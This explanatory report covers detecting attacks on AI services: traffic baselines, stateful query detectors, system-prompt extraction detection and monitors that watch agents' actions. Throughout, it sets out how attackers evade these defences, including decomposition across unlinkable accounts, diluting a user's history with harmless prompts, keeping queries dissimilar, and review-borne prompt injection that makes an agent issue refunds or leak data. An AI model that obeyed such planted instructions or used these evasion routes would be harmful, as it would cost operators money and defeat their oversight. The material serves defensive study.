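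Deleting logs early can also prevent later investigation. If the shop deletes conversations after 14 days and a customer reports a strange refund after 30, nobody can find out which review or delivery note the assistant had read.

The shop can reduce the conflict by keeping different fields for different periods. A baseline mostly needs times, endpoints, lengths, error codes and token counts, which reveal much less than the text. The shop could keep these for a year and the text for two weeks, except for sessions under investigation. OWASP calls this exception a forensic hold, and also suggests storing hashes or summaries of tool arguments when the full values are too sensitive.

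A hash is a fixed-length code that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, so the shop can count a customer's requests without storing the customer's number. But a thief could hash every possible customer number and compare the results with the stored codes. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The shop can still trace the codes back to people, so it has to treat them as personal data. Hashing a whole message is less useful because investigators can use the hash to find exact repeats but not rewordings, and they can't read the message from it.

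### Building the baseline

The shop can compute the same few statistics for each endpoint and for each caller. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | Normal at the shop | Unusual | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | 1 to 12 messages an hour per customer | 300 an hour | A faulty page that keeps resending |
| Parameter values | One of six language codes | A temperature setting | A new version of the shop's app |
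| Prompt length | Half under 25 tokens, 99% under 400 | 6,000 tokens | A pasted email thread |
| Errors and refusals | 3% of tool calls fail, 2% of messages refused | 6 refusals in 20 messages | A customer rewording a reasonable question |
| Order of calls | A message usually follows a message | A change to the assistant's configuration follows a message | A staff member testing a new setting |

Percentiles suit measures such as length better than averages do, because a few pasted email threads can raise the average far above what most customers write. For refusals, the shop can calculate how unlikely a given count is. If 2% of messages normally lead to a refusal and refusals are independent, the chance of six or more in 20 messages is about one in 500,000. But refusals are not independent, because customers often rephrase a question the assistant has wrongly refused. Honest customers will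 therefore reach six refusals far more often than this calculation predicts.

For the order of calls, the simplest model is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next call depends only on the current one. Suppose the shop's API has endpoints for sending a message, uploading a photograph and updating the assistant's configuration. The shop counts what followed each call in past traffic and turns the counts into probabilities. The surprise of a step with probability *p*, measured in bits, is

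−log₂ *p*.

A step from one message to the next carries about 0.5 bits of information if its probability is 0.70, while a step to "update configuration" with a probability of 0.001 carries about 10 bits.

How the detector combines these values over a session affects what it can find. Three steps with a probability of 0.10 each, such as three photo uploads, also add up to 10 bits, because 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 is 0.001. A detector that uses only the total could not distinguish a customer who uploads three photos from one who has reached the configuration, so it should also record the largest single value.

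A step that never occurred in past traffic has an estimated probability of zero, which makes its surprise infinite, so a single harmless new step would outweigh everything else. A common remedy is to add one to every count. With 10,000 recorded steps after a message and three possible next calls, an unseen step then has a probability of 1 in 10,003 and a surprise of about 13 bits.

The shop should also keep separate chains for staff and customers, because staff routinely update the configuration, but a customer doing so is alarming. Even then, the model can't detect many logic attacks. A customer who lies about a return only sends messages, so every step carries 0.5 bits of surprisal.

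### How baseline detectors perform in tests

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a baseline on queries to language models. The attacks were attempts to copy a model, not logic attacks, but they pose the same difficulty because each query looks normal. The detector works on a window of traffic, which may come from one account or many:

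1. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The detector takes a window of 1,500 new queries, *x*, and draws an equally large sample of past benign queries, *y*.
3. It computes the average similarity among the new queries, plus the average among the old ones, minus twice the average between new and old: mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*). The result is near zero if both groups come from the same kind of traffic.
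4. It repeats this with 20 benign samples and averages the results. It raises an alarm if the average is higher than 95% of the scores from comparisons of benign traffic with other benign traffic.

The detector therefore needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 combinations of attack and benign traffic. It flagged every window in which at least 25% of the queries belonged to an attack, 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries, and 59.0% of those with 5%. It also flagged 0.3% of benign windows, compared with between 7% and 17% for six older methods adapted to the same task.

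The low false-positive rate may not carry over to a real service. Most of the benign queries came from public research datasets, such as film reviews or questions about encyclopedia articles, and each set is probably more uniform than a company's traffic. Liu and colleagues also found that PRADA, a baseline detector designed for image queries, transferred badly to text. Its original procedure flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers.

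Yang and colleagues tested the order of requests more directly with BacAlarm, a detector for broken access control, where users reach data or functions they have no right to. In one of their examples, an attacker alternates between their own login cookie and a stolen one. Each request is valid, and only the switching is abnormal. Because real labelled examples are scarce, they had a language model write the training traffic. They built a test set of 45,765 requests by hand from two open-source applications, the social network software HumHub and the note-taking tool Memos.

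BacAlarm's average F1 score for finding violations was 81.6%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of violations found). An older method, which learns fixed rules about who uses which resource, scored 26.3%. BacAlarm raised no false alarms in six of the eight groups of functions, but in one of the other two, its figures imply a false-positive rate of about 15%. Recall was 98.3% in that group and 62% in another group from the same application, so an operator would need to measure accuracy separately for each part of a service.

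In *BLADE*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect attacks without reading the requests. Their system records the size and timing of network packets, which remain visible when the content is encrypted, and classifies 50 connections at a time. It learned normal use from ten volunteers on a test blog. Dong and colleagues report an average precision of 96.6% and recall of 98.1%, but no false-positive rate.

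Dong and colleagues' results for attacks spread over several connections are hard to rely on, because the precision, recall and F1 for all three such attacks match, to four decimal places, the figures for three different attacks on a separate public dataset. This suggests a copying error in one of the two tables. The method may also suit a blog better than an AI API. They found six clusters of normal operations on their site, whereas a chat assistant receives legitimate questions and attacks through the same operation.

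### What vendors claim

Vendors sell the same idea as a finished product. Security Boulevard's *Rethinking API Security*, an industry article on business logic attacks, recommends "real-time behavioral baselines" that use machine learning to model normal API use. It claims these can expose unexpected sequences of actions and repeated requests that stay just under a rate limit. The article gives no test data or error rates and cites no independent test. Akamai's statistics on behavioural attacks don't include error rates either.

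The academic tests aren't evidence for these products either, so a buyer can't infer a particular product's error rates from them. Liu, Yang and Dong, each working with colleagues, compared research prototypes with other published methods, and none of them tested a commercial behavioural product. Their results do show that comparing traffic with a baseline can reveal some attacks that look normal one request at a time.

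### Unsolicited traffic on exposed servers

A company that runs an open model on its own server may receive requests from strangers before it has any customers. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured this traffic with a honeypot, a decoy that records whoever contacts it. The honeypot imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open models, which requires no login by default. It returned prepared answers instead of running a model. Four copies, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, ran for 84 days from June 29 to September 20, 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

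About 79% of the requests only asked for the software version or the available models. Another 19% or so sent the supposed model something to process, and most of the prompts were trivial:

| Type of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | Multiply 7 by 8 |
| Repeating a word or number | 5,687 | Reply with only this number |
| Questions about the model or its system | 4,148 | Which model are you? |
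| Greetings | 2,988 | Hi |
| General knowledge or creative writing | 2,008 | The capital of France |
| Reversing a string | 1,536 | Spell a random word backwards |
| Requests for toxic content | 19 | Making an illegal drug |

Elzer and colleagues think callers used the simple tasks to check whether a model was answering and how capable it was. A filter for harmful content would therefore have found almost nothing. The median address sent two or three requests to any one copy, although the busiest sent 63,690. A limit on requests per address would have stopped the busiest callers and missed most of the others.

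The choice of endpoint was more informative. Only 3,983 requests, or 1.4%, tried to download, create, upload or delete a model, but these included some of the clearest attacks. Some callers entered file paths instead of model names to try to reach stored passwords and cloud credentials. Others tried to make the server run cryptocurrency-mining software. A shop whose website never uses these endpoints can recognise and block such requests without statistics.

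A honeypot has no legitimate users, so the study can't measure how many legitimate requests a detector would flag. Elzer and colleagues report that some of the traffic came from legitimate scanning services, such as Shodan and Censys. They observed no indirect prompt injection, and a shop that requires a login would receive a different mix of attacks. But the results are relevant to companies that accidentally expose a model server. Elzer and colleagues cite a separate survey that counted 152,137 exposed Ollama endpoints over 362 days.

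### When the baseline is wrong

A new feature or a sale can make honest customers look like attackers. If the shop starts accepting photographs, the order of calls changes on the first day, and a sale can triple the request rate. The shop can expect this if it logs its releases, and it can give the new endpoint a separate baseline. Liu and colleagues recommend regularly recalculating thresholds from recent traffic that the operator trusts. But the faster a baseline adapts, the more easily a patient attacker can shift it by gradually making more unusual requests.

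New customers have too little history to judge. If 2% of messages are normally refused, about 4% of honest customers will have at least one refusal after two messages, which puts their refusal share at 50% or more. The shop can avoid these false alarms by starting every customer with a typical record, such as one refusal in 50 messages. A customer with one refusal in their first two messages then has a share of two in 52, or 3.8%, and this moves towards their own rate as they write more. However, an attacker who succeeds within three messages never builds up enough history to stand out.

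Liu and colleagues found the same difficulty with small windows of traffic. In a test of five of their 14 combinations, with attacks making up 10% of the queries, their detector flagged 93.6% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of windows of 100. OWASP suggests logging new agents more closely and giving them fewer tools until they have a record of reliable behaviour. It also advises trusting an agent less after its model, tools or operator change, and warns that a malicious agent could behave well for a long time to earn trust.

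A baseline can also learn from attacks. A model server that had been exposed for months, for instance, might treat arithmetic questions from strangers as normal. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing attack queries into the supposedly benign reference traffic:

| Attack queries in the reference traffic | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attacks flagged | Windows with 10% attacks flagged |
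|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the baseline traffic consisted of attacks, the detector learned to treat that share as normal. It accepted windows containing exactly 5% attacks and flagged most of the clean ones. A sudden rise in alarms on ordinary traffic can therefore indicate a contaminated baseline. An operator who responds by raising the threshold would hide the problem and miss more attacks.

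Normal use is hard to learn for agents because their traffic is irregular. An agent that handles a late delivery may need four calls one day and 60 the next, and its retries after a timeout can resemble an attacker's failed attempts. Government guidance from the UK and its partners warns that agents can act faster than people can review, and that their range of tools and behaviour makes their actions harder to explain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This variety also makes unusual steps harder to detect with a sequence model. If an agent chose evenly among 200 operations, every step would have 7.6 bits of surprise, and a 10-bit step would barely stand out.

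Narrower baselines help, such as one for each agent and type of task, but the organisation has to know which agent made each call. If several agents share an API key, their combined traffic looks like one erratic caller. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners therefore call for strong identity management alongside continuous monitoring. Separating traffic by agent also leaves less history for each baseline, so an organisation with many rarely used agents may not have enough to build a reliable baseline for any of them.

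## Linking requests over time and across accounts

A baseline built from counts and timings can miss an attack that a customer spreads across ten ordinary messages over a week. A detector can find such an attack only by comparing the messages with one another. Stateful detection does this by keeping a record of earlier requests and checking each new one against it. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, and several groups have since adapted it to language models.

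### Attacks that exist only as a series

Some attackers send a series of requests because they don't yet know what will work. They slightly alter a photograph of an intact lamp, or reword a request for the system prompt, and use each answer to choose the next attempt, so many of the requests are near-copies of each other.

In multi-turn steering, the attacker starts with a harmless subject and moves towards a forbidden one in small steps, so each message looks like a natural continuation of the last. The final answer still contains something the model should have refused, so a check on that answer could in principle catch the attack.

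That check fails against decomposition, in which the attacker splits a forbidden task into parts that innocent people also ask about, then combines the answers elsewhere. None of the individual answers has to be prohibited, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who used a language model to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

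Brown and colleagues also measured how much decomposition helps an attacker. A small open model split each of 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions into parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and worked out an answer from the replies. Without help, the small model scored close to chance. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all the rest. The best jailbreak in the test raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition to 50.6%. Decomposition had no such advantage against models that refused less often, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which several jailbreaks did better. All these models are now more than a year old.

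### Measuring the distance between requests

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector for attackers who search for adversarial examples, such as the altered lamp photograph. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Training teaches it to give similar lists to an image and a rotated or brightened copy, and different lists to different images.
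2. The detector stores the list for every image that an account has sent recently.
3. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the *k* stored images closest to it and averages their distances. Chen and colleagues used *k* = 50.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the operator can close the account.

To set the threshold, they treated the classifier's training images as a stream of normal queries and chose the value at which the detector would flag 0.1% of them.

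A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers per photograph, *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1.5. Two customers of the shop each send a new photograph that the encoder places at (4, 3). Each has sent four photographs before:

| Earlier photograph | Customer A | Distance from (4, 3) | Customer B | Distance from (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | (4.0, 2.7) | 0.3 | (4.0, 3.6) | 0.6 |
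| Second nearest | (4.3, 3.4) | 0.5 | (7, 7) | 5.0 |
| Third nearest | (3.4, 3.8) | 1.0 | (10, 11) | 10.0 |
| Farthest | (9, 15) | 13.0 | (9, 15) | 13.0 |
| **Average of the nearest three** | | **0.6** | | **5.2** |

The detector flags customer A, who has sent several versions of one picture. Customer B retook one photograph but doesn't trigger an alarm, because the other pictures are different enough to keep the average distance high. Averaging over several neighbours therefore prevents a single retake from causing an alarm. It also means that the detector can't raise an alarm until it has stored *k* images.

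Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. One needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, and the other needed 14,720 and set off 288. The detector clears an account's record after every alarm, so both attacks set off one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible with *k* = 50. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence makes the attacker open a new account after each alarm, so the number of alarms measures the attacker's cost in new accounts.

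An attacker who knows about the detector can alter each image before sending it, making the queries less alike while keeping the classifier's answers useful. The most effective version used a neural network trained to make these changes. It succeeded in 76% of trials and set off 97 alarms on average, or about one per 138 queries. The attacker would need far fewer accounts than before, but still nearly a hundred for one image.

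The records take up little storage. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time, so a customer who used the full allowance for 100 hours would send 10.8 million images. The encoded versions would take up 5.5 gigabytes. An important limitation is that the tests used a standard collection of tiny pictures of unrelated objects, while a company's real traffic may contain many more innocent near-copies.

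### Comparing each request with everyone's

If a detector compares each customer only with their own past, an attacker can divide the search among many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removes this option by comparing each new image with earlier images from all callers. The detector rounds the brightness values in an image to coarse steps, cuts the result into short overlapping strips and computes a hash of each strip. It keeps a small set of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. A slightly altered copy has mostly the same rounded strips, so its fingerprint shares many hashes with the original's.

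Blacklight flagged most attacks after two to six queries. It rejected each flagged query instead of closing the account, so the attacker did not get the answers needed to continue. Attacks on a classifier protected this way never succeeded, while they succeeded 78% to 100% of the time with the 2019 detector. Li and colleagues found that the older detector flagged under 2% of the queries in an attack, as expected if it raises one alarm per 51 queries.

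However, the attacker also learns from each rejection that two images were too similar. An attack called OARS uses this to work out how different its queries have to be. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OARS succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight. The paper proposes linking each new image to the most similar earlier one and judging the shape of the resulting network, not just how similar one pair is. An attacker's search produces a tree that keeps growing as the attacker tries variations and continues from the best one, while unrelated images don't form this pattern. This method lowered the success rate of OARS to 4.1%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

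### Why ordinary business traffic sets off alarms

Such low false-positive rates depend on normal requests being different from one another. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed how this limits detection. A simplified version of their argument assumes that the encoder preserves distances. Suppose two normal requests are a distance *M* apart on average, and the detector treats any two requests within a distance τ as suspicious. If the operator tolerates this for a share α of normal pairs, the remaining share, 1 − α, must be more than τ apart. The average distance is therefore at least (1 − α)τ, which gives

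τ ≤ *M* / (1 − α).

With an average distance of 10 and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold can't be higher than 10.1. If normal requests are only 1 apart on average, it can't be higher than 1.01, and an attacker whose queries differ by slightly more than that will go undetected. In practice, the threshold usually has to be much lower than this limit. In tests on up to a million images, Hooda and colleagues confirmed that detecting more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and that the trade-off got worse as the attacker's queries moved further apart.

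A live detector compares each new request with many earlier ones, so chance matches become more likely as the record grows. If 0.01% of normal pairs match by chance and the matches are independent, a request compared with 1,000 earlier ones has a 9.5% chance of matching at least one.

Business traffic is often repetitive because software writes much of it. The shop's website might have a button that sends "Where is my order?" with the order number filled in, so thousands of customers send almost the same sentence. A nightly job that summarises reviews sends the same instructions hundreds of times. Chat also makes whole requests harder for a detector to compare, because each request to the host repeats the conversation so far.

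The shop can avoid many of these alarms by encoding only the newest message and removing text its own software added. It can compare messages from the button only with others from the same customer. The nightly job can have its own key and baseline, provided nobody else can use the key.

Another option is to look at the answers as well as the requests. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) found that still pictures from a security camera caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. The paper's detector therefore also examines the classifier's confidence scores for a series of similar images. In a search, each image depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. The score for "intact" might go from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. Stills of an undisturbed shelf would give scores that vary without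 a trend, such as 0.95, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.95. Once the detector has at least 15 similar images, it uses a standard statistical test to check whether each score is related to those before it.

The results on a collection of larger photographs, averaged over five attacks, were:

| Detector | Attack queries found | False-alarm figure |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
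| Similarity and score history | Nearly 100% | 6% |

The new detector's false-alarm figure reached 9% for one attack. Lee and colleagues define this figure in one place as the share of benign queries flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that are benign, so it can't safely be compared with false-positive rates from other work. They also shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would remove any gradual change. A separate test with stills in their original order produced no false alarms, but footage in which daylight slowly fades might still make the scores drift.

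### Repeated attempts to extract a system prompt

A language model's reply doesn't come with a single confidence score of this kind, so detectors for language models mostly compare what the messages mean. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, applied the network idea to attempts to extract a system prompt. Their detector, AdvGuard, runs at the gateway and needs neither the system prompt nor the replies:

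1. A small classifier scores each message alone and blocks obvious attempts.
2. The detector encodes each remaining message by its meaning and links it to the most similar earlier one in the session if the two are similar enough.
3. Linked messages form clusters. The detector adds up the similarities in each cluster and uses a statistical test to pick out any total that is unusually high.
4. A neural network examines the shape of that cluster and decides whether it looks like extraction. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

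The last step is there because honest users also produce large clusters, for example when they revise a text or a piece of code many times. The total similarity doesn't show how the messages are related. Four links with a similarity of 0.8 each add up to 3.2 whether a customer revised each version into the next or sent four variations of one opening question. AdvGuard therefore builds a second network in which each link becomes a point, and two points are joined if their links share a message. The chain of revisions then has three joins, and the four variations have six. Neither shape alone indicates an attack, so the neural network learns from labelled examples which shapes are typical of extraction.

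Nayan and colleagues tested four published extraction methods, mixing one attack message with nine benign ones. AdvGuard's recall was 91% to 100%, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. The biggest improvement was on LeakAgent, which uses a trained model to write the attack messages. AdvGuard's recall there was at least 94%, compared with about 71% for LLM Guard and 35% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which both judge one message at a time. The check added 33 milliseconds on average.

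AdvGuard analyses a cluster's shape only once the cluster contains 30 messages. Until then, it relies on the single-message classifier, so an attacker who needs only 20 harmless-looking questions would never face the later stages. The threshold also makes the false-positive results harder to interpret. The benign conversations in the test averaged between 4 and 12 turns, so they give little indication of how AdvGuard would treat a customer who rewrites the same complaint many times. Two of the attack methods let the attacker adapt to the assistant's responses, but neither was designed to keep its messages dissimilar, which would be the obvious way to evade this detector.

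### Reading one user's history

Similarity between requests is a poor way to detect decomposition because the parts of a task can be about different things. For example, a cover letter doesn't resemble an answer to an interview question, but both can help someone get a job. The detector has to judge what a user's requests could accomplish together.

Brown and colleagues took biology questions that leading models refuse and others that the models readily answer, and split both into parts in the same way. They then tested whether detectors could tell the two kinds of parts apart. They first tried detectors that read one prompt at a time. One of these, Llama Guard 3, had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so the parts remained harder to recognise even in conditions that favoured the defender.

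They then gave the detector a record of each user's past prompts. The simplest record holds the most recent ones, up to about 100, but an attacker can empty it by sending 100 harmless prompts after the harmful ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 prompts with the highest harm scores from the user's whole history, whatever their age. A language model read these together and judged whether the user was pursuing something harmful. If so, the service would refuse the user's later requests. The AUC for decomposition was:

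| Detector | One prompt at a time | The user's 30 most suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The record helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, probably because connecting 30 prompts takes more reasoning than scoring one. The record requires one extra model call per request.

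Harmless prompts still weaken the detector, because they can take up the 30 places in the record. Suppose an attacker hides 20 parts of a task among 380 harmless prompts, and the prompts are as hard to tell apart as those in the test. The classifier that scores harm has an AUC of 0.76, so about 91 of the harmless prompts (24%) would score higher than a typical part of the task. Many of the parts would therefore never enter the record. Brown and colleagues found that diluting the attack in this way considerably increased the false positives of every detector they tried.

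The evidence for the per-user monitor is also thin. Brown and colleagues selected the 50 biology questions in the main set from several thousand candidates. They kept a question only if strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. They took the strong models' agreement as proof that the answer was correct. They simulated users' histories by drawing up to 400 prompts at random, whereas a real person's history follows their work and interests. One small model generated all the attacks used for training and testing. However, the benign users also asked about biology, which makes attacks harder to detect than they would be among the mix of subjects on a general service.

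### Stopping the answer that completes a task

A monitor can also track a task as it unfolds and block the answer that would complete it. Suppose a forbidden task needs three pieces of information, A, B and C. The monitor records that the user has received A and B, and blocks the next answer if it would supply C. Users who need only one or two of the pieces for an innocent purpose still get them.

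Sun and colleagues describe several monitors that work this way. DecomposedHarm assesses a dialogue as it accumulates. TurnGate looks for the earliest reply that would give the user everything needed for a harmful task. Paranoid Monitors separates recording what has happened from judging it. All three performed well when given the whole history in which the attacker collected the answers.

This approach requires someone to work out which combinations of information are dangerous. That may be practical for a shop with a few secrets, such as the wording of refund approvals, the names of the staff who issue them and the limits on their authority. If a customer already has two of these, the assistant can decline to give the third. There are far more possible combinations for a general-purpose model, and its monitor has to recognise most of them without a list. Similar methods can track an agent's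 tool calls instead of a user's questions.

### Linking accounts

The per-user monitors need all of one person's requests to arrive under one stable identity. Often they don't, even without an attacker, because all the shop's customers reach the host under one key. The shop can send a keyed hash of each customer number, which lets the host link each customer's requests without learning who the customer is.

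Attackers can also spread their requests across several accounts. If 40 new accounts each ask the assistant ten questions about its instructions, they send 400 messages in total, but none of them reaches AdvGuard's minimum of 30. AdvGuard can't combine their messages because Nayan and colleagues excluded cooperation between accounts from the attacks it is meant to find.

To find such a group, a provider can encode each conversation from all its accounts, or a summary of it, cluster those with similar meanings, and examine clusters that involve many accounts. Similar content alone is weak evidence that accounts are linked. If a courier loses a van of parcels, hundreds of honest customers may ask the shop the same question within an hour. The suspicion is stronger if the accounts also share a payment card, were opened within minutes of one another, or connect through the same network, although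 families and offices share such details too.

Providers have published little about how well linking requests works. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic's Clio system groups millions of conversation extracts to find coordinated abuse, but its published description includes no quantitative evaluation. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers split their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic responded partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. The case shows that a provider can act on linked activity, but it does not show how many accounts the attackers used or whether clustering found them.

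In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that no monitor relying only on requests and their visible details can reliably stop decomposition without blocking many honest users if the attacker can retry and use identities the service can't link. Part of the protection therefore has to come from making identities harder to obtain or easier to link, because a better classifier would not solve this. Services can ask for a verified phone number or payment card, charge for new accounts, or restrict sensitive functions to customers with a history. Brown and colleagues add that frequent switching between accounts may itself look unusual.

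A detector's value depends partly on the price of an account. The strongest attack on the 2019 image detector set off 97 alarms. If each alarm closes an account that costs 10 cents to replace, the attacker pays less than $10. With verified accounts at $20 each, the same attack costs $1,940. Stricter checks also turn away some honest customers and require the company to hold more personal data, so the shop might apply them unevenly. It already ties every refund to a paid order, which is a fairly strong form of identity, but anyone with a free account can ask the assistant questions.

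## Watching what the model and its tools do

Account checks don't stop indirect prompt injection when the attacker never opens an account. For example, an attacker can plant instructions in a product review that a shop's AI assistant reads. The attacker can word the review in countless ways, but can only get money from the shop if the assistant calls the refund tool. That call contains a tool name and an order number however the review is worded. If the customer only asked when a lamp would arrive, a monitor can detect that nobody requested a refund.

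The call also shows whether the attack worked. A classifier that reads only the review gives the review the same score whether the assistant obeys or ignores it.

### The harm window

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford compared monitors that judge an agent's actions with monitors that judge the content of the conversation. Each monitor is a second model that reads the conversation while the agent works and scores how suspicious the conversation is. They measured whether each monitor raised a flag, and also when it first did so, because nobody can recall stolen data once an agent has sent it.

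They call the useful period the harm window. It opens with the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful. It closes with the first tool call after the agent commits to the attacker's overall goal, or with that commitment itself if no call follows. In one of their examples, a user leads an agent step by step into stealing a company's financial data:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
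|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email that asks staff for their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Announces that it will send the email | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the staff portal with a stolen password | In the window |
| 67 | Announces that it will send the financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The median window was 10 messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection. The two were usually the agent's message stating what it would do and the tool call that followed.

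To stop the refund within a two-message window, a monitor has to check the announcement or the call itself, and the shop's software has to hold the call until the check finishes. A monitor that runs every ten messages will usually find the attack after the refund has gone out. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks an agent's steps periodically and stops the agent before its next step if it finds something wrong. Such a detector can prevent an injected action only if it checks at nearly every step.

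A median window of ten messages leaves more time for a slower check, or even for a person to look, but many windows are short. In 423 of the 1,059 decomposition conversations with a marked window, the agent's first harmful commitment was to the overall goal, so the monitor had about as little time as it would with an injection.

### The conversations and the monitors

The benchmark contains 6,219 conversations:

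| Part | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1,165 | 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks with several steps |
| Decomposition with distractions | 582 | The same harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in |
| Refusals | 1,644 | Copies of harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing |
| Injection | 2,828 | 1,881 in which the agent obeys a planted instruction and 947 in which it doesn't |

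Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for a general language model, and three used safety models built to classify text. The table shows four of the prompts, run on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. The thresholds allow the monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag in window |
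|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message; how harmful its action is | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | – |
| The whole conversation; how malicious the latest action is | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the conversation; how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

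The second and third monitors received the same conversations. Asking about the agent's latest action instead of the intent behind the tasks lowered AUC by 0.01 on decomposition but raised it from near chance to 0.99 on injection. The pattern was similar with Qwen3.6 27B as the monitor, with injection AUC rising from 0.69 to 0.99.

The low score of 0.52 doesn't show that a content monitor fails to notice injections. Every conversation in the injection part contains a planted instruction, including the 947 that count as harmless because the agent didn't follow it. The monitor that judged intent gave 63% of those harmless conversations the highest possible score. It had probably noticed the planted text but couldn't tell whether the agent had acted on it. A shop might still want to know about failed attempts so that it can remove the review, but it couldn't use this monitor to decide which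 conversations to stop.

The safety models did better than the intent monitor on injection but worse than the best action monitors. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.80 and Qwen3Guard 0.63, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 on decomposition. These models sort text into categories of harmful content, none of which describes an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Giving Llama Guard a policy written for the benchmark made no difference on injection.

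### Early flags and refused requests

Most monitors flagged the great majority of decomposition attacks, but even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the other flags came early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and counted as early only because the start of the window was labelled too late, while one had no basis in the conversation.

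A shop might welcome many of these early warnings, so the timing score understates how useful the monitors are. But honest and dishonest work look most alike during preparation, since a real IT department also writes to staff about passwords.

The timing figures also depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose to give the best timing on the test conversations themselves. When they instead set the threshold beforehand using separate harmless conversations, the monitor that judged the latest action placed its first flag in the window in 21% of decomposition attacks, down from 43%. For injection attacks, the figure hardly changed, at 94%.

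The refusal copies test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or only to how the conversation sounds. Each copy is identical to a harmful conversation until the agent declines to continue. With Gemma 4, the latest-action monitor flagged 47% of the copies in which the agent refused the first harmful step and so did no harm. The monitor that judged intent flagged 95%. It often scored the refusal as highly malicious, apparently because a sentence such as "this looks like fraud" reinforced its assessment of the task. At a company whose agent already refuses many bad requests, reviewers would therefore spend much of their time on failed attacks.

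The 10% limit on false alarms is already generous. At a 2% limit, no threshold was usable for five of the six combinations of attack type and main prompt that the researchers tried with Gemma 4.

### What an action monitor costs

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every step soon processes far more text than the conversation contains. Take a conversation of 30 messages with 150 tokens each, half of them from the agent. A monitor that reads each message once processes 4,500 tokens. One that reads everything so far whenever the agent writes processes

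150 × (2 + 4 + … + 30) = 36,000 tokens,

or eight times as many. If the conversation doubles in length, this total roughly quadruples. The monitor's own output adds to the bill. With open models, the researchers took the average of five scores for each message, which meant generating five short explanations.

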